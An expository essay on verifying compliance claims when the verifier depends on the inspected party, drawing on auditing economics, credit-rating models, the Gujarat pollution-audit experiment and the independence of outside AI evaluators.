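# Verifying compliance claims when the verifier depends on the party being verified

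## Claims, verifiers and the ways a verifier can depend

Verification means examining evidence to find out whether a claim is true. In one common form, a party makes a claim about its own conduct and somebody else checks it. Outside accountants examine company accounts, laboratories measure factory emissions, monitors confirm that relief food has arrived, and specialist testers examine AI models whose developers call them safe. Very often, the party making the claim also has power over the one checking it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe how American law requires every publicly traded firm to submit its financial reports to independent outside auditors, whom the firm itself hires and pays. The auditors, however, write for investors and lenders.

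A *compliance claim* is a statement by a party that it has kept a rule, standard or promise. A *delivery claim* is a statement that goods or services reached their intended recipients. The *inspected party* is whoever makes the claim. Delivery claims are often harder to check because the inspected party's own records show what it sent, while the claim is about what arrived. A *verifier* is a person or body that checks another party's claim. An *auditor* is a verifier that compares conduct with a stated standard and gives a finding. An *evaluator* is a verifier that tests AI models or examines how a developer trains, uses and safeguards them.

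Only some claims can be verified. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, uses "verification" only for claims about past events and existing results. For claims about future use, it uses a weaker term, "validation", which means confirming that a claim is plausible. A verifier can therefore confirm or refute an AI developer's statement that it tested a model before release, but can only assess whether the developer's statement that the model will do no harm next year is plausible, however good the evidence.

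### Self-reports, customers' checks and third-party checks

In a self-report, the inspected party checks itself. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), AI guidance from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recognises that insiders have the relevant material at hand, that internal methods are more mature than outside ones, and that outside evaluations often start from internal work. However, organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and the NTIA concludes that self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough. Publishing self-assessments may not solve this problem, because people who expect outsiders to read their findings have a reason to look less hard for faults. Software and insurance trade associations, whose members have an obvious stake in the matter, made this argument to the agency.

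A customer or donor may do the checking instead. ISO/IEC calls this "second-party" assessment, in which the checker has a user's interest in the thing it checks. A shop that inspects the toys it has ordered is an example, and a charity that visits the clinics it funds is a looser one. Such a checker has a reason to care about the answer, although a donor may also want good news to pass on to its supporters.

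A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being checked. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a laboratory that tests a toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toy maker nor the buyer. Sources classify government agencies differently. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers under second-party checks, but notes on audit types from another ISO text, reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, list government agencies as third parties.

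These labels only partly show how independent a verifier is. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the inspected party and under its control is carrying out a first-party check, which is a self-report. The toy laboratory passes the ownership test, but the toy maker may have chosen it, paid it and sent it the sample. Whether the laboratory's certificate is more than a self-report depends on powers that can't be determined from who owns the laboratory.

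### Six channels of dependence

*Dependence* means the inspected party's power over the verifier's appointment, pay, access, evidence, publication or future. A restaurant owner who claims to keep a clean kitchen could hold any of these powers over an inspector.

| Channel | What the inspected party controls | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who the verifier is | The owner picks one inspector from a list of five. |
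| Pay | The verifier's fee | The inspector's fee comes out of the owner's till. |
| Access and notice | What the verifier sees, and when | The owner admits inspectors on Monday mornings only, after a phone call the Friday before. |
| Custody | Evidence and instruments | The owner swabs the worktops himself and posts the swabs to the laboratory. |
| Publication | What outsiders get to read | The owner decides whether the report hangs in the window or goes in a drawer. |
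| Later reward or punishment | The verifier's prospects | The owner has four more restaurants and will choose an inspector for them in the spring. |

An inspected party that controls the appointment of its auditor can engage in *auditor shopping*, which means choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable finding. Control over access includes control over when the auditor visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visits at the developer's discretion, periodic visits, visits triggered by a particular event, and unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion. Only unannounced visits deny the inspected party a chance to prepare.

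*Custody* is physical or technical control of goods, samples, records or instruments between their origin and the verifier's report. It can matter even when the verifier is honest, because a laboratory can report accurately on a swab that someone tampered with before it arrived. A common remedy is a *backcheck*, in which another body takes a second, unannounced measurement to test the first verifier's report. In AI testing, custody also covers the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without consent, since a model that has already seen a test can pass it without having the quality the test measures.

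*Redaction* is the removal of material from a verifier's report before publication, usually at the inspected party's request. It is a milder form of control over publication than an outright ban, which is rare. Some redaction is legitimate, such as when a report would expose a security weakness. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would state whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

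The last channel is the easiest to overlook because it can operate without anything happening during the check. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's pay never vary with its findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable result. They also want auditing firms to avoid relying on any one client for revenue. Other professions commonly set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They concede that firms auditing AI developers might struggle to meet such a limit because there are so few frontier developers.

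A verifier that takes no payment from the party it verifies can still depend on that party through other channels. METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use). METR (2026) also acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on non-public information.

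A verifier can also depend on whoever owns the equipment, who need not be the inspected party. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, to test AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and the exercise's report credits them as co-authors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The paper also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access were at most partially independent. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run, repeat and sustain tests. Even so, a verifier can have full control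 over what it tests and still depend on others for the means to repeat those tests.

### Independence and competence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. Neither definition covers skill. A passer-by would be independent of a chemical plant but unable to inspect it properly. A retired engineer from the plant would know where to look for faults, but might be reluctant to find them. A missed fault alone is therefore weak evidence of dependence, because an independent but unskilled verifier would have missed it too.

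A verifier's competence and independence can conflict. Accounting firms long argued that deep consulting ties to a client made them better equipped to audit its complicated books. Moore and colleagues report this argument and reject its conclusion, but not the premise that insiders often know the most. The problem is more acute in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit, that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they hold, and that recent employees work only as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They admit that a lead auditor could then serve as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

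Regulators have often accepted the appearance of independence. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a test based on what a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude about the auditor's objectivity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, requires audit firms to rotate the lead partner every five years. As Moore and colleagues point out, the firm itself can stay, so it still has an interest in keeping the client.

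### Falsification and bias

A dependent verifier can go wrong in two ways. It can falsify its report by giving a result it knows is wrong, or it can sincerely reach a mistaken judgement that suits the party it depends on.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that most failed audits result from sincere error and very few from deliberate collusion. Its main evidence is a series of experiments on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. The researchers told them that the prediction would stay secret from the other side and could not affect the ruling, so they had no incentive to distort it. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants. Neither paying for accurate predictions nor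 having participants write an essay for the other side made a measurable difference. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves.

In one variation, participants learned their role only after they had read the file. The gap shrank substantially, and almost all the pairs quickly agreed on damages. This suggests that self-interest had shaped how people read the evidence more than what they chose to say about it afterwards. Auditors know who the client is before they open the books, so their reading is open to the same bias.

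These experiments do not justify the word "impossibility". The participants played opposing sides in a dispute, whereas an auditor has a professional duty to be neutral and may face penalties for failing in it. Moore and colleagues make a more moderate claim in their theory of "moral seduction", which holds that pressure to slant conclusions builds gradually and that most professionals do not notice it. If they are right, an evaluator's sincere assurance that nobody influenced its findings is poor evidence that nobody did.

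Threats of punishment can deter a verifier from lying, but they do much less about bias in a verifier who believes what he has written. Changing who appoints and pays the verifier can reduce both problems. The risk of bias also depends on how much judgement the check requires, and deciding whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" requires a great deal. An inspector who reads a meter uses little judgement, so a badly wrong figure from a working meter points towards falsification or carelessness.

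### Terms from AI development

Several AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules for judging and limiting severe risks from their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes the usual procedure as two assessments by the developer's own staff, one of what the model can do and one of whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders can supplement either assessment, but the frameworks mostly let the developer decide whether they do. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using it "when available and feasible".

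A *model checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from one point in training. A developer may give evaluators one checkpoint and release a later one. The findings then apply to the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes on a model's properties and risks, commonly at release. It often cites outside evaluators, but it is still a self-report because the developer writes it.

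Most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints through an API, which lets software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. This testing can show how a model answers, but not whether staff followed the safety framework, who read the warnings, or how the company uses the model internally. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company for a period with access to internal systems and staff, could examine these things directly.

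### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show how informative a report is when the verifier has something to lose by it, but the results depend on assumptions about what each side wants and knows. Field experiments can randomly assign verifiers to different rules of appointment and pay, so that differences in their reports can be traced to the rules, although a result from one industry in one country may not hold elsewhere. Records from inspection markets cover far more checks, with real money at stake, but clients choose their inspectors, so an inspector who seems lenient may simply have attracted unusual clients.

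Historical cases show in detail how an inspected party steered a check, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, because successful deceptions tend to stay out of the record. For AI developers, the evidence consists largely of system cards, contract terms, evaluators' reports and statutes. These documents establish what the parties agreed to, disclosed or must do, but without something like a backcheck, they cannot show how often a developer's claims about its own compliance are false.

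## What theory says a dependent verifier's report is worth

A report is useful to a reader only if it could change what the reader believes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the change. It uses the chance of compliance before the report (the prior), the verifier's pass rate for compliant parties, and its pass rate for non-compliant ones. The chance of compliance after a pass is the prior times the pass rate for compliant parties, divided by the overall pass rate.

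Suppose 800 of 1,000 factories comply with an emissions limit, so the prior probability of compliance is 80%. An independent verifier, which makes honest mistakes, passes 95% of the compliant factories and 10% of the noncompliant ones. A dependent verifier passes 99% of the compliant factories and 80% of the noncompliant ones.

| | Independent verifier | Dependent verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among 800 compliant factories | 760 | 792 |
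| Passes among 200 non-compliant factories | 20 | 160 |
| Chance of compliance after a pass | 97% | 83% |
| Chance of compliance after a fail | 18% | 17% |

A pass from the independent verifier raises the chance of compliance from 80% to about 97%. A pass from the dependent verifier raises it only to about 83%, because a factory that broke the limit would probably have passed too. If the verifier is equally likely to be either kind, a pass raises the chance to about 90%.

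A fail from the dependent verifier still lowers the chance of compliance to about 17%. Because this verifier has an incentive to pass its clients, it fails only 8 compliant factories, and 40 of its 48 fails are correct. A finding against a verifier's own interest is therefore still strong evidence. Such findings are rare, however. The dependent verifier catches 40 of the 200 noncompliant factories, while the independent one catches 180.

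This holds only if the verifier has no reason to fail compliant parties. An inspector who can extort money by threatening a bad report has such a reason. It also doesn't apply to small criticisms, because a verifier can list a few trivial faults to make an overall pass look hard to earn, with almost no harm to the inspected party.

### Discovering a breach and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports what it has discovered. According to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*, this is one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality.

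The dependent verifier in the example catches 20% of offenders. It might discover 90% of breaches and report only two in nine of them. A candid but unskilled verifier would also catch 20% if it discovered one breach in five and reported every breach it discovered. Training would help the unskilled verifier but do little for the dependent one, which already knows about most of the breaches.

Dependence can also make a verifier less likely to discover violations. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreements to misreport a check's findings from agreements made before the check, in which the inspected party pays the supervisor not to monitor. A verifier that accepts the second kind of deal can truthfully report finding nothing wrong.

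### Collusion between the verifier and the inspected party

Economists usually study such deals with a three-level model that Tirole set out in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published 1986). A principal (whoever relies on the report) wants work done but cannot observe it well. An agent (the inspected party) does the work, and a supervisor (the verifier) observes the agent and reports to the principal.

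In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the owner can observe every payment among the three, she can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and set the worker's pay according to his report. If the worker can pay the engineer secretly, this arrangement fails, because every fault the engineer leaves out raises the worker's pay and the two can share the increase. The report then carries no information, and the owner is better off not hiring an engineer.

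The engineer earns the same fixed wage whether his report is true or false, so even a small favour can persuade him to file a false one. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be non-monetary. He also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which may explain why some governments move civil servants between posts.

The engineer is still useful in some versions of the model. If the owner later learns something about the true quality of the parts, perhaps from customers' complaints, she can tie his pay to what she learns. She can also outbid the worker. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, calculates the cost of outbidding when secret payments lose some of their value because the parties must disguise them. Suppose a manager stands to lose $100 if an auditor hands over proof, and only 60% of any secret payment benefits the auditor. The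 shareholders must then pay the auditor $60 for the proof, which leaves them $40 better off. If disguising the payment loses nothing, the reward uses up the entire gain, so making secret payments harder to deliver helps the shareholders even when it does not stop them.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006) reach a more pessimistic conclusion for a principal that cannot commit in advance to auditing. If the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud do not make auditing worthwhile.

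One remedy is to add a verifier who will not collude. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) let shareholders choose between internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are costly but never collude. The best contract may use external audits at random. Occasional audits can be enough because the manager and the internal auditor do not know in advance whether anyone will check their account.

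But an incorruptible outsider may not exist. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) therefore assume that every supervisor can be bribed, and have two of them examine the same agent at the same time. For example, if the agent gains $100 when both conceal the truth, it can offer them at most $50 each. The principal promises $60 to a supervisor who exposes the other's lie, and imposes a penalty worth $60 on the liar. If the other supervisor lies, telling the truth earns $60 instead of $50. If the other tells the truth, a supervisor who lies receives the $50 bribe but pays the $60 penalty, losing $10. Each supervisor therefore does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does, provided that the two cannot coordinate.

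Sending a second supervisor only occasionally costs less than always running two full checks, but Kofman and Lawarrée show that collusion then survives if the supervisors always know, or never know, who went first. Their solution is to tell the second supervisor his position only some of the time, without letting the agent know whether the supervisor has been told. A supervisor who knows that he is second can collect a reward by exposing the first, so he demands a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay.

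Some auditors would refuse a bribe even without a reward for doing so. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarree point out that a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Tolerating some collusion may cost the principal less, but the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence.

### When truthful reporting pays

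A simple condition captures much of this reasoning. Suppose that a verifier has found a breach. If it conceals the breach, it receives a bribe or favour worth *B* and keeps future business worth *F* that a truthful report would have cost it. A backcheck follows with probability *p* and detects the concealment with probability *d*, in which case the verifier suffers a loss *L*. The expected value of concealment is *B* + *F* − *pdL*. Truthful reporting avoids the loss and forgoes the gains, so it pays when

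*p* × *d* × *L* > *B* + *F*

If another body backchecks 20% of reports and detects 90% of the concealed breaches it checks, a verifier that conceals a breach has an 18% chance of exposure. To deter concealment, the loss from exposure must be more than about 5.6 times the gain. A laboratory with $50,000 to gain must face a loss of about $278,000, or $1.1 million if the other body backchecks only 5% of reports. This might be more than the laboratory owns. Raising a fine beyond what the verifier can pay adds no deterrence, but the threat of losing a licence or going to prison can still deter it.

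The future business *F* may be worth much more than any bribe, as when a laboratory hopes for ten more years of contracts from a chemical company.

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 paper found that fining the inspected party more heavily also raises the bribe it is willing to pay. Suppose the fine for a breach is $1 million and concealment still leaves an 18% chance of paying it. Concealment then saves the party $820,000 on average, so it would offer a bribe of up to that amount. To be deterred from accepting, the verifier must stand to lose more than about $4.6 million if caught. Doubling the fine doubles both the maximum bribe and the loss needed to deter the verifier. Kofman and Lawarree do not conclude that fines should be low, since they find auditors useful only when the manager's liability is high. Their result suggests that a regulator who raises the fine for a breach should also raise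 the penalty for hiding it, or pay for more backchecks.

Paying verifiers a bounty for each breach they report would also make truthful reporting more attractive, but it would give them a reason to invent breaches, so an unfavourable report would lose its special credibility. The collusion models mostly rule out invented breaches by assumption. Suzuki's auditor cannot falsify proof, and in the prisoner's dilemma model a supervisor can falsify evidence only with the agent's help.

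Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that more frequent audits do not help the principal if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but that more frequent and more accurate audits both help if the auditor can forge it. Her result concerns how often the auditor examines the agent, so it is not an argument against backchecks on the auditor.

### Shopping among honest verifiers

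An inspected party can get a misleading pass without corrupting anyone. Suppose a non-compliant factory can approach five honest verifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that all five fail it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The factory has about a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish while hiding the fails.

A compliant factory would almost certainly get a pass too. With the same 80% prior, a published pass now implies about a 91% chance of compliance, compared with 97% when the factory has only one try. With sixteen verifiers to choose from, an offender's chance of getting a pass is over 80%, so a pass obtained by shopping among honest verifiers is as weak as evidence as one from the dependent verifier.

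The reader is misled because the factory hides the other results. Someone who saw all five reports, one pass and four fails, would put the chance of compliance below one in a thousand. Requiring the inspected party to disclose every verifier it approached, and what each concluded, can therefore do much to keep readers from being misled, even if no verifier becomes more honest.

These figures depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. If they all use the same flawed test, a factory that fails with one verifier will fail with all of them, so it gains nothing by shopping around for another, but five passes are also hardly more convincing than one.

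### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Shopping also changes how verifiers behave, because they know that a disappointed client can go elsewhere. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model this problem in *The Credit Ratings Game*, which looks at credit rating, where companies that sell bonds and other investments pay agencies to judge the risk of default. In the model, agencies want business, companies can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

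In a 2010 version by Bolton and colleagues, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments ever default. An agency announces its fee and receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality. It then proposes a rating, which the issuer either pays to have published or declines. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. Sophisticated investors allow for inflated ratings, but trusting investors do not, and a good rating is valuable to the issuer because of what trusting investors will pay.

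A default acts like a backcheck in this model. If an agency knows an investment is bad, and bad investments default 40% of the time, the damage to its reputation from a default must be at least 2.5 times the fee to keep it honest. If a boom reduces defaults to 10%, the damage must be at least ten times the fee. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict more ratings inflation in booms, when there are also more trusting investors. They also predict more for large or repeat issuers, since those clients are worth more to the agency. Researchers can test these predictions with data from the housing boom.

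They find that two competing agencies can serve the market worse than a monopoly. Two ratings could give investors more information than one, but the second agency also gives the issuer another chance to find a favourable rating. They first show that this result holds for a broad range of assumptions. When they add a second period, so that an agency's reputation depends on its past ratings, it holds throughout the model. Competition does not always have this effect. In their earlier model of banks that recommend their own products, it unambiguously reduced overselling.

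The model also helps show which problem each remedy addresses. If the issuer pays upfront regardless of the rating, the agency no longer gains by inflating it. The issuer can still hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating. Upfront payment may weaken the agency's incentive to do careful work, so they also see a case for overseeing its methods.

### Whether reputation keeps verifiers honest

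Verifiers often reply that their reputation is worth more than any one client. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Let *s* be the share of a verifier's future business that comes from one client, and *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false report for that client. If the verifier reports truthfully, it loses the client and keeps 1 − *s* of its business. If it lies, and exposure would destroy the firm, it keeps 1 − *q* on average. Honesty is then better for the verifier when *q* is greater than *s*.

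A verifier with one client worth 10% of its business therefore needs to face more than a 10% chance of exposure to be deterred from misreporting for that client. If the client is worth half its business, the chance must exceed 50%. This supports professional limits on fees from a single client, but such limits deter little if exposure is very unlikely. They may also be insufficient if an honest report drives away other clients. If the 10% client and others worth a further 20% of the business would leave for a more lenient verifier, the chance of exposure must exceed 30%.

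Reputation best keeps a verifier accurate when errors soon become visible, outsiders can trace them to the verifier, and those outsiders choose whom to hire. A lender that hires its own property appraiser, for example, can drop one whose valuations prove too high. For many certificates, however, the inspected party chooses the verifier and a regulator accepts a certificate from any approved firm, so a reputation for leniency may attract more work than one for accuracy. Bolton and colleagues make the related point that rules requiring fund managers to buy only highly rated investments may give managers a reason to take ratings at face value.

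Rare failures are another difficulty. If an unsafe dam has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, an inspector can pass unsafe dams for a long time before one collapses and exposes him. Until then, his record would look much like a careful inspector's.

A good record does not guarantee good conduct in future. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency may build its reputation through accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones. A reader who relies on the agency's past accuracy would be most exposed just after it starts inflating its ratings.

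### What the models leave out

The collusion models treat dishonesty as a calculated choice. In the prisoner's dilemma model, for example, a supervisor learns the truth without effort and decides what to report. Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that real supervisors may shirk, or frame an innocent agent to blackmail it, but set both problems aside. The models also don't account for sincere bias, which a backcheck by someone who shares it may not reveal.

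The models also mostly assume that the supervisor can see the evidence and that the principal wants the truth. But an inspected party that holds the samples can control what the supervisor sees. The principal may be a donor that wants good news, or a regulator that would rather not reveal that it missed a problem for years. Neither would have much reason to pay for the backchecks that the theory recommends.

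The 80% pass rate for non-compliant factories was an assumption, because the theory does not supply such numbers. The worth of a dependent verifier's pass depends heavily on this rate. Estimating the real rate requires a second measurement that the inspected party does not control, as in a field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

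## Experiments on who appoints and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on how auditors' reports change when the inspected party no longer chooses or pays the auditor. The researchers ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator. They also used backchecks to estimate how often auditors working under the old system had reported false results.

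### Gujarat's audit market

The audits go back to a 1995 lawsuit that farmers brought over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private audit firms, which had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the board.

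The court had included several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. This limit is stricter than the American rule for company accounts, which lets the same firm stay, but the plant still chose the next firm.

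Audit prices were low enough to suggest that the safeguards were not working. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 Indian rupees (INR), or roughly $200 to $300. Among plants that disclosed what they had paid, the average was about INR 24,000. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about INR 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, and industry tried to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

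### The design of the experiment

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the existing one as a control group.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The plant chose its auditor. | The researchers assigned an auditor at random. |
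| Pay | The plant paid a negotiated price, on average about INR 24,000. | A central pool paid a flat INR 45,000. |
| Backchecks | Auditors expected none. | Auditors knew that 20% of readings would get an unannounced backcheck. |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. |

Engineering colleges did the backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. They were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they never competed for the work they were checking.

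To set the accuracy payments, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged the results across pollutants to give each auditor a score, with zero meaning that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the least accurate quarter INR 35,000, which kept the average fee at INR 45,000.

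Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants. They did not warn the auditors, and they did not use the results to set anyone's pay or share them with the board. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

### How the backchecks exposed false reports

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small particles and droplets in the air, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, but according to the backchecks, 59% did.

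The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% of them between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. Honest readings could cluster there too if plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the backchecks should have found the same cluster, but only 19% of their readings fell in that range.

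The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure slightly below the limit than to measure and document a very low one. A sincere bias in favour of clients is unlikely to make clean plants look dirtier, so this pattern is better evidence of invented readings than of honest misjudgement.

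Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings in the control group were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the readings auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

Some of this gap could have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the backchecks were a surprise. Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that it would, if anything, make the new system's effect look smaller, because plants facing a stricter auditor had more reason to prepare. Advance notice could still inflate the 29% figure for the old system, but it does not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

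### Reports under the new system

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violating reading as compliant. The share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, from 29% to about 5%. Some misreporting probably continued, because 39% of the new system's audit readings for particulate matter were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

These figures allow a rough version of the Bayes' rule calculation for a real market. The last row of the table assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, so it gives the highest value a pass could have had.

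| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Chance of compliance after an auditor's pass, at most | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was compliant from 56% to at most 66%. For particulate matter, the chance rose from 41% to at most 44%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a pass. The same figures imply that auditors passed at least 65% of all violating readings, and at least 88% of those for particulate matter. An assumed pass rate of 80% for non-compliant factories is therefore realistic for this market.

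### The same auditors under both systems

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, so those that joined might have been more honest or more skilled than the rest. Duflo and colleagues therefore compared the reports that the same firm filed under each system. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second.

Across all firms, readings in the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance, and the difference remained within the same firm, at 18 points. The same firms also reported pollution 0.13 standard deviations higher under the new system. For one measure of water pollution, a difference of this size equals 89% of the legal limit, enough to move many plants from compliance to violation.

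Firms that filed lenient reports for paying clients filed stricter ones for plants assigned to them, so a lack of skill was not the main problem. The comparison also counts against the idea that the higher fees simply gave firms the resources to do better work everywhere, because firms could have spent the extra money on their control-group audits too.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings directly with backchecks, which adjusts for real changes in pollution, but this sample was much smaller and the difference could have been due to chance. Audit firms could also employ several teams, so the comparison can't rule out that some sent their more careful staff to the plants where they expected backchecks.

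### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that had also received extra government inspections in a separate experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one.

Water pollution accounted for most of the fall. The estimated reduction in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' own research network, reports that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, which overstates the evidence for air.

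The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limit, which polluted less but still exceeded it. The estimated fall in average pollution is also sensitive to a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine.

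The board's penalties help explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the board was likely to punish them, while plants slightly over the limit were much less likely to be punished.

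The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They stressed that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for lenient ones. Without backchecks, auditors receive a higher fee whether or not they measure anything. Auditors who are backchecked but not randomly assigned still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. In the condition for truthful reporting, random assignment reduces the future business at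 stake, backchecks raise the chance of exposure, and a better fee increases what an auditor loses if it is struck off.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy payments began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the payments themselves had an effect, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so another change at that time could have contributed. There was also tentative evidence that backchecks mattered, as auditors who had recently had a control plant backchecked became more accurate at other control plants, apparently because they realised that it could happen again.

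Earlier research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Together, these results give little support to reforms that only raise auditors' pay.

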